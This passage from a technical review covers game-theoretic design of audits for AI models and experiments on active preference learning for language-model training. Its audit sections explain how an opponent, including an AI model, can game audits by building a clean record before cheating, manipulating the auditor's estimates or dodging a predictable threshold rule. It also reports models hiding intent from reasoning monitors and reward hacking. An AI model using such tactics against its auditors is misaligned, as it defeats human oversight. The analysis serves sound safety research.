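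A small example shows why equal attractiveness matters. An opponent gains 10 from an undetected violation in category A and 4 from one in category B, and loses 10 if caught in either. The auditor can run 0.6 audits per period on average. If it audits A with probability a and B with probability b, the opponent's expected payoff is 10 − 20a from a violation in A and 4 − 14b from one in B.

| Policy | a | b | Expected gain in A | Expected gain in B |
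|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always favor A | 0.60 | 0 | −2.0 | 4.0 |
| Even split | 0.30 | 0.30 | 4.0 | −0.2 |
| Equalized | 0.42 | 0.18 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Full deterrence | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |

A risk ranking would correctly put A first, but if the auditor spends the whole budget there, the opponent can switch to B and gain 4. An even split also lets the opponent gain 4, this time from A. The best split makes the opponent's gain from A, 10 − 20a, equal to its gain from B, 4 − 14(0.6 − a). This gives a = 14.4/34, or about 0.42, and limits the opponent's gain to about 1.5. Full deterrence requires 10/20 + 4/14, or about 0.79 audits per period. With a budget below 0.3, the auditor should check only A, because A is then still more attractive to the opponent than an unaudited B.

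The auditor could also deter the opponent with 0.6 audits by raising the penalty for getting caught from 10 to about 15.4. If it can do neither, it can still choose where the violation happens. The opponent is indifferent between A and B under the equalized policy, so if violations do less harm in B, a slightly higher audit probability in A is enough to push the opponent to B.

### Why commitment can beat secrecy

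An auditor who decides afresh each day whether to audit has a problem. If its audits work, they find nothing, and it will be tempted to stop. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyze this for a "solver" AI that produces answers and an auditor that may check them, where neither commits to anything. In the equilibrium of their basic model, the solver behaves well with probability

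(v − k)/(v + f),

where v is the auditor's reward for a catch, k is the cost of an audit and f is the cost of a false alarm. With v = 10, k = 1 and f = 2, this is 75%. The auditor checks with a probability equal to the solver's gain from misbehaving divided by what it loses if caught. With the values for category B, that is 4/14, or a little under 29%.

The auditor checks more than a quarter of the answers, and a quarter of the answers are still bad. If it could commit to checking 29%, the solver would no longer gain from misbehaving and would stop, with practically the same number of audits. Without commitment, a larger penalty would not improve the solver's behavior, because the penalty does not appear in the formula for good behavior. It would only make the auditor check less often.

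A bandit algorithm rewarded for faults caught has the same weakness. Where its audits deter faults, they stop finding any, so the algorithm moves the audits elsewhere. A company that wants deterrence should therefore set minimum audit probabilities that stay in place even when the audits find nothing.

Blocki and colleagues reject keeping the audit odds secret by analogy with cryptography, where a good algorithm stays secure even when everyone knows it. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, point out that someone facing a hidden policy responds to the audit rate they believe in, so hiding the policy deters no better than publishing it if that belief is no higher than the true rate. This seems right, but if people overestimate the rate, secrecy deters them more until experience corrects them. An AI model that goes through thousands of audited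 attempts in training would probably learn the real rate quickly.

### Many opponents and honest bystanders

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, extend the problem to many people at once, such as applicants for a benefit who may misreport their assets. A false claim of type k is worth

pay(k) − p(k) × pen(k),

where pay is the payment, p the audit probability and pen the penalty. The best policies again equalize. If u is the value of the most profitable lie, people whose honest payment is above u tell the truth and those below it lie. The auditor then uses the lowest probabilities that keep every other lie from being worth more than u.

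Das and colleagues judge each policy by the worst equilibrium it allows. In one of their examples, half of the applicants are entitled to 1 and half to 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming 2 is 4. Just above an audit probability of 25%, everyone tells the truth and the agency's payoff is almost 1.88 per applicant. At exactly 25%, applicants entitled to 1 are indifferent between lying and telling the truth. They might all lie, which would cut the payoff to 0.25. No policy is exactly optimal, because the agency can always do slightly better by moving the audit probability closer to 25%. In practice, staying slightly above 25% prevents the lying and reduces the payoff very little.

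A fixed budget makes the worst case more worrying. Suppose there are 1,000 such applicants and the agency can audit 200 of the high claims. If everyone is honest, 500 people claim 2 and each faces a 40% chance of an audit, so a lie is worth 0.4, less than the honest payment of 1. If everyone claims 2, the chance falls to 20% and a lie is worth 1.2. Both situations are therefore equilibria. The formula from Das and colleagues shows that the agency needs more than 250 audits to rule out the second.

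Das and colleagues prove that an agency that pays for each audit and has no fixed cap on audits gains nothing by looking at the claims before setting its audit probabilities. The result requires that no single applicant can shift the overall pattern of claims and that penalties rise no faster, in proportion, than payments. An applicant cares only about the audit probability they end up facing, so some fixed set of probabilities can produce any behavior that an adaptive policy can. The proof also assumes that the agency knows how common each type of applicant is, so it does not rule out a benefit from learning over time.

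In this model audits never accuse the innocent, and larger penalties can only help. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti drop that assumption. They study firms such as lenders, which score applicants and can check some of what they say. Faking stops paying when

p × Δ ≥ D,

where p is the chance of detection, Δ is how much worse off a caught faker is than an accepted one, and D is what faking gains over the next best option. Suppose half the applicants are qualified, acceptance is worth 1, faking costs 0.2 and Δ is 2. The unqualified have no honest way in, so D is 0.8 and an audit rate of 40% deters them. Suppose also that an audit wrongly flags 10% of the honest people it covers. At an audit rate of 39%, the lender decides about 68% of cases correctly. At 40%, this jumps to 98%. It then declines, reaching 95% when the lender audits everyone, because the extra audits have no fakers left to deter and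 only add false accusations.

Applicants respond only to the product of the audit probability p and the penalty Δ, but the balance between the two matters to people who are wrongly accused. A firm that does not bear their losses prefers few audits and the harshest penalty the law allows. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's analysis, a planner who counts the harm of false accusations prefers more audits and milder penalties. When faking becomes more tempting, this planner raises the audit rate and does not change the penalty.

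The same paper finds that deterrence is much harder to plan when people have several ways to cheat. Someone who can fake either income or assets will keep cheating until both are risky, so deterring only one does not stop them. With a hard cap on audits, finding the best set of cheating methods to deter is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. If the auditor can buy more audits at a fixed price each, the problem can be solved efficiently. Even the best policy usually leaves some cheating, because the people with the least to lose take the most auditing to deter.

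### When the opponent supplies the data

The company will rarely know these payoffs and has to learn from its own audits, but the audited party produces the data. A run of clean checks is good evidence of a low fault rate only if the party's answers don't depend on how the auditor will respond to them. An opponent who knows that a clean record leads to fewer checks has a reason to build one before cheating.

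*Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) studies an auditor that has no prior knowledge and cannot impose fines. In each of T rounds, a planner gives a resource, such as computing time, to whichever of K agents reports the highest value for it. The planner can audit the winner afterward, and its only punishment is to exclude a liar from all later rounds. A lie gains an agent at most 1 in the current round. If the planner audits the winner with probability p and the agent expects V from future rounds, the agent has nothing to gain by lying when pV is at least 1.

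With a fixed audit probability, the total loss of value is at most K(K − 1)/p. For five agents, 10,000 rounds and p = 10%, that is a loss of at most 200 for 1,000 audits. Dai and colleagues improve on this by auditing an agent less when it has more to lose. Their probability is

p = 4(1 + K²)/((T − t) × q × c), or 1 if that is smaller,

where T − t is the number of rounds left, q is the agent's estimated share of wins and c is a minimum value that at least one agent always places on the resource. The total loss is then at most K², or 25. If the five agents win equally often and c is 0.5, the formula gives about 3,400 audits in 10,000 rounds and 8,200 in a million. To guarantee the same loss, a fixed probability would have to be 80%, which means 8,000 and 800,000 audits.

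The threat of exclusion becomes less effective as the final round approaches. In this example, the planner audits every winner in the last 1,040 rounds, and in the final few even certain exclusion deters nobody.

The planner's estimate of q is vulnerable because it comes from rounds in which the agents chose their reports. Suppose that on honest data the estimate would be badly wrong with probability 1/T. An agent can stay honest for the first half of the data and then misbehave only if chance has already pushed the estimate toward an error. Ordinary confidence bounds average over all the ways the data could turn out, so they don't account for an agent that decides whether to misbehave after seeing part of the data. In a simplified version of the problem, Dai and colleagues find that the failure probability they can guarantee weakens from 1/T to 1/√T, or from 0.01% to 1% over 10,000 rounds.

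One remedy is to let agents object to an estimate. If the estimate q is too high for some agent, the planner audits that agent too rarely, and its rivals object because they lose out. If q is too low, the agent itself objects because it faces too many audits. The planner estimates again after any objection. This relies on agents knowing one another's habits and having opposing interests, which might not be true of copies of one AI model. The guarantee is also weaker in one respect than the one for fixed-probability audits. It is only that a good equilibrium exists, while the bound for fixed-probability audits holds in every equilibrium.

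A learner can sometimes still learn from manipulated data. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) studies a learner whose opponent has a limited budget for distorting the data. It proves a lower bound on regret for a given budget and shows that a simple learning rule matches that rate. In one example, the distortion helps the learner by partly canceling a bias in the learner's estimates.

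An auditor can be slow to learn even when the people it audits don't plan ahead. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti consider an auditor who meets a new person each round and sees only its own payoff. If there is one way to cheat, regret over T rounds grows as T^(2/3) in the worst case. With ten ways, their general guarantee applies only after a trillion rounds. They add that people who return repeatedly could mislead the auditor by cheating less than they would like for a while.

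### What adversarial bandits guarantee

Adversarial bandit algorithms are designed for payoffs that an opponent controls. The best known, EXP3, keeps a running score for each option using inverse probability weighting, and picks options at random with probabilities that rise exponentially with their scores. Over T rounds with N options, its regret against the best single option in hindsight grows no faster than about √(TN log N), whatever payoffs the opponent picks.

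Das and colleagues use EXP3 for an agency that does not know the mix of applicant types, which may change every round. The algorithm chooses among about 2m² equalized audit policies, where m is the number of types. Applicants see the policy for the round and settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the agency. Regret over T rounds still grows only as √T, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the average regret per round. The proof works because applicants respond only to the current policy, so each policy has a definite payoff in each round, regardless of what the agency did before.

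An opponent who plans ahead breaks that condition. The comparison in hindsight holds the opponent's past behavior fixed, but a deterrent is meant to change how the opponent behaves. Suppose an audit costs 1 and a caught violation saves 10. If 9% of items are violations, an audit saves only 0.9 on average, so the best fixed choice in hindsight is never to audit. A learner that settles on this choice has no regret, but it loses 0.9 per item for as long as the opponent keeps to 9%. If the opponent has category B's payoffs, committing to audit 29% of items would cost only 0.29 per item and deter all violations.

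This reverses the roles in the audit game, with the opponent committing and the auditor responding. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* proves that this reversal can happen to every no-regret learner. If the opponent plays its best commitment in every round, the learner converges to the best response, so the opponent gets at least what it would get by moving first. The paper calls a learner manipulable if, in some game, an opponent can do better than that by a margin that does not vanish. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) reports that in some games standard no-regret algorithms are also Pareto-dominated, meaning another algorithm does at least as well against every type of rational opponent and better against some.

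Learning works better in typical games than in the worst ones. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) finds that a leader who starts out uninformed can learn effectively against a fully informed, strategic follower in most games. Waiting before acting on new data also helps the auditor, because it delays the benefit of misleading it and so makes deception less attractive to an opponent who discounts the future. The same paper notes that an earlier guarantee for opponents who plan ahead assumed that they discount the future more than the learner does. That is plausible for a thief who needs money this week, but there is no obvious reason to expect it of an AI model.

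### Whether the penalty model fits AI

The equalized policy works well only if the payoffs used to compute it are accurate. If an undetected violation in category B is actually worth 6 instead of 4, the policy from the example leaves the opponent a gain of 3.2, while the best policy for the true values would leave 2.4. A developer who trains a language model can compute the payoff of any given answer with the reward model, but doesn't know which bad answers the reward model gives high rewards to.

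*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters against two reward models with the same measured accuracy. Neither reward model verified facts. One favored confident details, and models trained against it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests. The two models trained against the other did so in 17% and 30% of tests, but left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. The two reward models created very different incentives, so a developer would have to measure the incentives for each reward model before setting audit probabilities.

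Deterrence in these models depends mostly on penalties, and nobody can fine an AI model. A developer who only blocks the bad outputs it finds cancels the gain from them but adds no penalty. In the two-category example, the opponent then expects 10(1 − a) from A and 4(1 − b) from B. The best use of 0.6 audits is to put them all on A, but this still leaves the opponent an expected gain of 4, and full deterrence requires checking everything.

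In training, the closest equivalent to a fine is a deduction from the reward, which makes the behavior less likely. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentivized" only in this sense, without assuming that the model thinks about rewards. They trained a coding model together with an AI auditor, while a bandit algorithm continually adjusted both models' rewards. The system produced 52% fewer coding hallucinations than the best baseline. This result is encouraging for the use of penalties in training, although the study involved no human reviewers.

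The economist Gary Becker's theory of deterrence implies that a fine of 50 with a 2% audit rate should work as well as a fine of 5 with a 20% rate, since the expected fine is 1 in both cases. This prediction failed when Wang and colleagues tested it on their models. At the same expected fine, each tenfold increase in the audit rate raised the share of comparisons that the trained model won by about four percentage points, while rare audits with severe penalties barely did better than no audits. Frequent audits may have helped for a reason other than deterrence, because an audit in their setup also replaces the flawed reward with a more accurate one, so a 20% audit rate corrects ten times as many rewards as a 2% rate. Whatever the reason, a developer who can run only a few audits cannot count on large penalties to compensate.

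The same experiments included a targeted rule, which audited an answer when one reward model's score exceeded another's by more than a threshold. Random auditing was as effective per audit. Under the targeted rule, slightly more training samples than expected landed just below the threshold, which Wang and colleagues call a first sign that models learn to evade a rule they can anticipate. This fits the theory's prediction, but the evidence is weak because the excess was small and the models were tiny by current standards.

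Whether language models respond rationally to an audit policy depends on whether they are shown the expected payoffs. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) let models choose what to report about the factors behind an answer. When each option was listed with its expected payoff, the models switched almost deterministically between policies. They mostly hid the factors when the amount of auditing was proportional to what they reported, and mostly told the truth when audits did not depend on the report. When they were given only a description of the policy and had to work out the best choice themselves, they chose the truthful report much less often. Publishing a good policy may therefore do little to make a model honest if the model cannot work out that honesty is its best choice. In simulations with perfectly rational reporters, making 10% of the auditing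 independent of the report was enough to make the truth the best choice in 98.4% of cases.

Training can have the same effect as this reasoning, because it strengthens whatever behavior earned more reward, including behavior that avoids detection. Wang and colleagues cite work in which training a model against a monitor that read its reasoning taught the model to hide its intent. Retraining also changes a model somewhat, whereas a fine leaves a human offender the same person, so audit probabilities that suited the model before retraining may not suit it afterward.

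Deducting reward has no effect on a deployed model that is no longer learning. The remaining threats are retraining, withdrawal and fewer permissions, and they deter only a model that understands them and has goals they would frustrate. Exclusion, the punishment in Dai and colleagues' mechanism, would do little to deter a model that is about to be replaced. Many copies of a model also run at once and tend to behave alike, so they are more likely than benefit applicants to all lie together and overwhelm a fixed audit budget. For such a model, random audits are easier to justify by the faults they catch and the training data they provide than by deterrence.

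## Experiments on active preference learning

An audit during training also produces a label, and a team with few labels will want the ones that improve its model most. Researchers have tested many rules for choosing which pairs of outputs people should compare. Some report that well-chosen comparisons improve a model as much as ten times as many ordinary ones, while others find no gain over random pairs.

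### Early results

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari game players from comparisons between two short clips of behavior. They used several reward models to predict which clip in each pair would be preferred, and requested labels for the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They called this rule a crude approximation and found that it did worse than random queries in some tasks. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, summarize the results as an improvement in around three quarters of the tasks.

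The gain also depends on how much data the learner starts with. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) includes a task in which a simulated robot learns to run. With 50 starting comparisons, choosing queries on which an ensemble disagreed gave a score of 41.6, against 34.2 for random queries. The gap was smaller with 25 starting comparisons, which were probably too few to train a useful ensemble, and with 100, which were enough for a good reward model anyway.

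Gleave and Irving tried the idea on language, with real human labels. They used a dataset of 92,858 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and a reward model with 417 million parameters. They selected up to 4,096 comparisons, choosing each from 16 drawn at random by uncertainty sampling, ensemble disagreement or Thompson sampling. None of these methods did significantly better than random selection.

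To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with those of a reward model trained on the full dataset, so that they knew the true probability behind every label. An ensemble is useful for choosing what to label if its members disagree most where its predictions are most wrong, but the rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect match. They suspect that the ensemble's members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model. Pretraining several models separately might fix this, but it could easily cost more than the labels it saved.

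*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The language model's own probabilities imply a prediction of which answer a person will choose. Other things equal, the training step is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability this prediction gave to the answer the person chose. A confident correct prediction (p = 95%) therefore changes the model very little, while a confident wrong one (p = 5%) changes it 19 times as much.

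Muldrew and colleagues requested labels for the pairs the model was most certain about, the opposite of uncertainty sampling. The model was wrong about many of these pairs, and the labels correcting those mistakes improved the results of training. This rule works only if the model is often wrong when it is confident, since otherwise most of the labels only confirm its predictions.

In the same year, Dwaracherla and colleagues reported a much larger gain with Gemini Nano, a small Google model. For each prompt, a rule picked two of 100 candidate answers, and a simulated person chose between them. Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 comparisons to match the performance that random pairs reached with 30,000. It also beat the best rule that used a single reward model with no uncertainty estimate. Infomax, which picks the pair with the most disagreement, did very well at first but later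 fell far behind, perhaps because it used labels to compare poor answers.

Dwaracherla and colleagues did not train the language model in these experiments. To measure progress, they had Gemini Nano write 100 answers to each new prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. This avoids the difficulties of reinforcement learning, but it leaves open whether the saving in feedback would hold if the language model were trained too.

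### A tenfold gain with two causes

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) updated the language model as well. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on 200,000 prompts and compared four methods.

| Method | When the models learn | Pair that gets a label |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | after all the labels are in | two random answers from the starting model |
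| Periodic | from scratch after every 25,600 labels | two random answers from the latest model |
| Online | after every 64 labels | two random answers out of 16 from the current model |
| Information-directed | after every 64 labels | the pair, out of the same 16, with the most disagreement |

The measure was the win rate, the average probability that the simulated person prefers the trained model's answer to the starting model's. The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate the offline method reached with 200,000.

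That comparison changes both when the models learn, in the step from offline to online, and which pair gets the label, in the step from online to information-directed. The information-directed method also has a more complex reward model, but the extra layers did not help the other methods. Asghari and colleagues conclude that both changes bring large gains, so the tenfold figure overstates what a team would save by adding active selection to a system that already learns online.

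Online learning helps because new labels cover the model's answers as it improves. An offline reward model is trained only on answers from the starting model, and later has to score much better ones. For every 64 labels, the online methods also train the language model on four times as many pairs scored by the reward model as the offline method does, and this extra training may account for part of the gain.

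With earlier online methods, performance improved for a while and then collapsed. In this kind of training, the signal for an answer is the probability, according to the reward model, that it beats another answer, minus one half. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant to every signal, and performance no longer collapsed.

The experiment used an ensemble of 100 small networks to choose pairs of answers. All of them read the same internal representation of the answer, and each adds the output of a trained network to that of a fixed random network. The random networks make the members' predictions differ until training data bring them into agreement. For one prompt, which asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the members disagreed least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most about the pair "positive" and "Neutral." A choice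 between the first two would give the reward model almost no information.

Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold gain, in which a million labels chosen this way would match a billion offline labels. They fitted the win rate after n labels with the curve

1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^−b,

using separate constants a and b for each method, and extended both curves. With one label for each of 200,000 prompts, the offline curve has to run 5,000 times past the end of the data. The advantage also has to grow a hundredfold while the number of labels grows fiftyfold. In the 2024 experiments every curve seemed to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues put down to the limited size of their reward models. The 1,000-fold figure is therefore an extrapolation that a plateau in either curve could change completely.

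### Pairs with a large gap in quality

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) looked for the pairs of answers that make the best training data. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they collected answers from 30 open-weight models of very different ability. An AI judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the answer with the higher average in each pair was treated as the preferred one.

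Two proposed rules favor pairs of answers with a large predicted gap in quality. Double reverse Thompson sampling draws one plausible reward model and takes the answer it scores highest, then draws another and takes the answer it scores lowest. DeltaUCB takes the pair whose gap could be largest given the uncertainty in the scores. For example, if one answer's score is 2 ± 0.5 and another's is −1 ± 1, their gap could be as large as 4.5.

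Melikidze and colleagues used each set of pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives the gain over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. They treat differences of at least 0.008 in the third column and 0.02 in the fourth as significant.

| Rule for choosing pairs | Answers judged per prompt | Gain of the language model, four benchmarks | Gain of the reward model |
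|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Large Qwen model against small one | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected with the two new rules produced a better language model than training on 60,000 random pairs. The claim of comparable results from one-sixth of the labels is based on this result. The reduction in labels was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full original dataset. The AlpacaEval 2 benchmark alone accounted for more than half of double reverse Thompson sampling's lead over random pairs.

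The method in the last row of the table makes the claim about labels harder to interpret. It pairs an answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters with one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion, and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. It uses no labels and still gave the best language model. So with DPO, much of the benefit seems to come from the contrast between a good answer and a bad one, and a judge's verdict on such a pair is almost entirely predictable. The method failed badly for reward models, and its results also dropped when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two similar training methods. The two new rules did well in all of these tests.

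The method saves labels but not computing, because all 30 models have to be run on every prompt before a rule can pick two of the answers. Melikidze and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest choosing in advance which models to run.

### When random pairs do as well

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared random and active selection in online DPO. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The labels came from three reward models of varying quality and from three sizes of GPT-5. Their active rule, which follows Muldrew and colleagues, first picks the prompts on which the model's answers are least predictable, and then the answer pairs with the largest predicted gap.

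Active selection had no consistent advantage. On the harmlessness prompts, it had the higher average win rate in six of the twelve combinations of model and judge, and random pairs did better in the other six. On general instructions, random pairs did better in six of nine combinations, the six in which a GPT-5 model was the judge. With the full GPT-5 as the judge, a 7-billion-parameter model reached a win rate of 54.7% after training on random pairs and 49.0% after training on active ones, so active selection left it no better than it was before.

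Oh and colleagues also tested general ability on seven standard benchmarks, because a model's win rate can rise even as the model gets worse. In one run, a reward model trained for safety judged the answers of Gemma-2B. By step 500, every sampled answer was empty, down from an average of 206 characters, yet the win rate was above 70%.

Active selection seemed to prevent some of these collapses. With the same model and judge, benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with random pairs and did not fall with active ones. However, each average covers only three runs, and the standard deviation of 15.9 points is consistent with one run losing about 28 points and the other two almost nothing. A model with 3 billion parameters showed a similar pattern with the weakest judge. On general instructions, though, the same model and judge showed the opposite, with an average loss of 9.4 points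 under active selection and none under random selection. Active selection may stabilize a fragile model with 2 billion parameters, but three runs per setting are too few to establish this.

One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random pairs, about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues conclude that the extra computation is hard to justify. That is true when the labels come from a cheap AI judge, but less clear when they come from people. At an assumed $4 an hour for the processor, the extra 172 seconds cost about $0.19, roughly the price of one human review in the earlier example. Each cycle collects a batch of labels, so active selection would pay for itself if it saved one or two human labels per cycle, but it did not reliably save any in these experiments.

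### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| Experiment | Candidate answers | Pairs the rule favors | Source of labels | Result against random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | existing pairs of summaries | uncertain or disputed | people | no gain |
| Zhao and Jun | existing pairs of answers | close and unsettled | people | more accurate reward model |
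| Dwaracherla and colleagues | 100 from a fixed model | two possible best answers | simulated person | a tenth of the labels |
| Asghari and colleagues | 16 from the current model | disputed | simulated person | further gain on top of online learning |
| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 from different models | large gap | AI judge | better language model from a sixth of the labels |
| Oh and colleagues | several from the current model | large gap | AI judges | no consistent gain |

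The conflict comes partly from the baselines. Asghari and colleagues report a tenfold gain over offline training, while Oh and colleagues compare against random selection that already uses online learning. A team could therefore get much of the tenfold gain from online learning and still gain little from choosing which pairs to label.

How the label is used matters even more. Infomax worked well for Asghari and colleagues, but produced a worse language model than random pairs did for Melikidze and colleagues. Asghari and colleagues used the labels to train a reward model, which then scored many other answers, so a label's value depended only on how much it improved the reward model. With DPO, the language model learns directly from the chosen pair, so two mediocre answers make a poor example even if the label is informative. Melikidze and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since infomax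 did no worse than random pairs when the labels trained a reward model.

Zhao and Jun also tested their rule, which favors pairs with a small gap whose sign is still in doubt, on a reward model. They used human labels from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. They kept the language model fixed and trained only a linear scoring layer on top of it, 50 labels at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, their rule predicted human choices more accurately than random selection and four other rules. It also did better on average when the resulting reward models were used to pick the best of eight answers to a new prompt, but some of the differences were within the margin of error. A linear layer is much simpler than a full reward model, and it closely matches the theory behind the rule.

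A preference for large gaps helped Melikidze and colleagues but not Oh and colleagues, probably because their candidate pools differed. Thirty models of different sizes write answers of very different quality, so a random pair will often miss the best contrast. Answers from one small model are much more alike, so a large predicted gap is more likely to be a prediction error. Oh and colleagues offer the related explanation that answers from the current model already suit training so well that a random pair is hard to improve on.

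The experiments also differ in how they estimate uncertainty. The uncertainty estimates from Gleave and Irving's ensemble were only weakly related to its errors. Asghari and colleagues also built every ensemble member on one pretrained model, so sharing a pretrained model does not seem to be enough to make an ensemble fail. Their fixed random networks may have kept the members different. Oh and colleagues used no ensemble, and they note that they tested only one active rule. Their result is good evidence against that rule in online DPO, but it provides little evidence about ensemble disagreement.

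In a large batch, the pairs with the most disagreement may all be about the same thing. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) combines disagreement with a second score that favors prompts unlike those already chosen. This approach resembles the remedies for missed clusters and matters most for a team that can retrain its model only occasionally.

Finally, the experiments measure success differently. A win rate depends on the judge, and the same labels can improve a language model's benchmark scores without producing a better reward model. The experiments support learning online more strongly than they support any particular selection rule. A team that trains a reward model has some reason to try selecting pairs by disagreement or close calls, and one that uses DPO has some reason to look for large gaps in a varied pool. Either team should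 also test random pairs with the same number of labels and the same online updates, since otherwise it can't tell what the selection rule contributed.

### Labels from simulated people

None of the six experiments in the table collected new labels from people. Two reused existing human labels, so they could select only pairs that someone had already judged. The other four used an AI model in place of a person, which could make active selection look better than it is.

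The simulators in the two Google experiments were reward models trained on real human feedback. Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulator agreed with about 75% of human choices on new comparisons. It was deliberately inconsistent. When shown the same pair twice, it made the same choice only 62% of the time on average, which corresponds to a preference of about 74% to 26%. Both simulators turned scores into choices with the same formula that the learning reward model assumes, which gave the learner an advantage that it would lose if real people choose differently.

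Human labelers also take shortcuts. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project in which a model trained on 60,000 human comparisons learned to copy the opening sentences of an article instead of summarizing it. That project's researchers thought that labelers under time pressure had preferred copies because their accuracy was easy to check. A simulated labeler without that habit would not have revealed the problem. Active selection could make the effect worse, because the pairs on which an ensemble's models disagree may also take people longest to judge.

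In both Google experiments, the simulator that supplied the labels also scored the final model, so learning to exploit the simulator's quirks would have raised the model's win rate. The empty answers in the experiments by Oh and colleagues are an extreme example of this problem, although the Google simulators were much larger than the models they judged and probably harder to exploit.

Delay is a more practical difference. Updating after every 64 labels means that 20,000 labels take about 310 rounds. A simulator finishes each round almost instantly, but if people needed an hour per round, labeling would take 13 days around the clock, and training would be paused for most of that time. Larger batches would reduce the waiting but make the method more like periodic training.

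### Dividing labels between people and AI

A team can also send some comparisons to people and let an AI label the rest. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) divides the work by prompt. The language model writes 20 answers to each prompt, and each reward model in an ensemble votes for the best one. With ten reward models, the entropy of the votes ranges from zero, when all vote for the same answer, to 2.3 (using natural logarithms), when each votes for a different one. Prompts with high entropy go to an outside judge. For the others, the ensemble labels the pair of answers it is most certain about.

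Singhal and colleagues never train the ensemble on its own labels, because that would make its members more confident in their own guesses. They also discard pairs to which the individual reward models assign near-even odds and, like BALD, keep those on which confident models disagree.

In tests on two models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, this method had a higher win rate than three others for the same number of outside labels. Its lead was smallest over another method that uses an ensemble to choose pairs. Some of the lead must come from the extra pairs that the ensemble labels without outside labels. The outside labels again came from a reward model that also scored the results. The larger test, on a model with 8 billion parameters, was run only once.

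The members of an ensemble can agree and still be wrong. If they all make the same mistake on certain prompts, the ensemble labels those prompts itself and no outside label corrects the error, which is another form of premature convergence. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) guards against this. Its model answers each question several times, and its confidence is the share of attempts that reach the same final answer. Outside labels go to the least consistent questions, and also to some consistent ones that are unlike any the model has already got right. A random sample of the consistent questions would be less targeted but could also catch unexpected kinds of error.

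With this method, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved from 23.5% to 43.6% correct on grade-school math problems after four rounds. The model reached 34.6% with random selection and 39.4% with the best of three older active rules. On competition math, the method started more slowly, with the model scoring 8.5% after the first round, compared with 11.4% for random selection. The method also has the model write new practice questions, so the choice of labels accounts for only part of the difference.

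Xu and colleagues give a formula for when AI labels help. If N people's labels are joined by M AI labels with error rate ε, the remaining distance from the best possible model shrinks by a factor of at least

√(1 + M(1 − 2ε)²/N).

With 1,000 human labels and 4,000 AI labels, the factor is 1.56 if 20% of the AI labels are wrong and 1.08 if 40% are. The formula assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. A judge that consistently favors long answers breaks this assumption, and adding more of its labels reinforces the mistake.

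### How selection can expose a biased judge

Active selection can make such a bias worse, even after a team has calibrated its AI judge against human labels. Suppose the judge gives the first answer a 70% chance of being preferred in two kinds of pairs, but people actually prefer it in 80% of pairs about code and 60% of pairs about personal advice. If the two kinds are equally common, people prefer the first answer 70% of the time, and the judge looks perfectly calibrated. If a selection rule then draws 90% of its pairs from personal advice, people will prefer the first answer in only 62% of the selected pairs, and the judge's estimate will be 8 points too high.

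Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, express the resulting error as the average of

δ(z) × X(z)

over the selected pairs z, where δ is the judge's probability minus the human one and X is the difference between the two answers' features. Positive and negative terms can cancel in the data used for calibration and stop canceling when a rule changes the mix of pairs.

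Their remedy is to estimate human preferences and the judge's bias together, and to choose pairs that help tell them apart. With a single quantity of each kind, the useful information in a set of judge labels is

A − C²/D,

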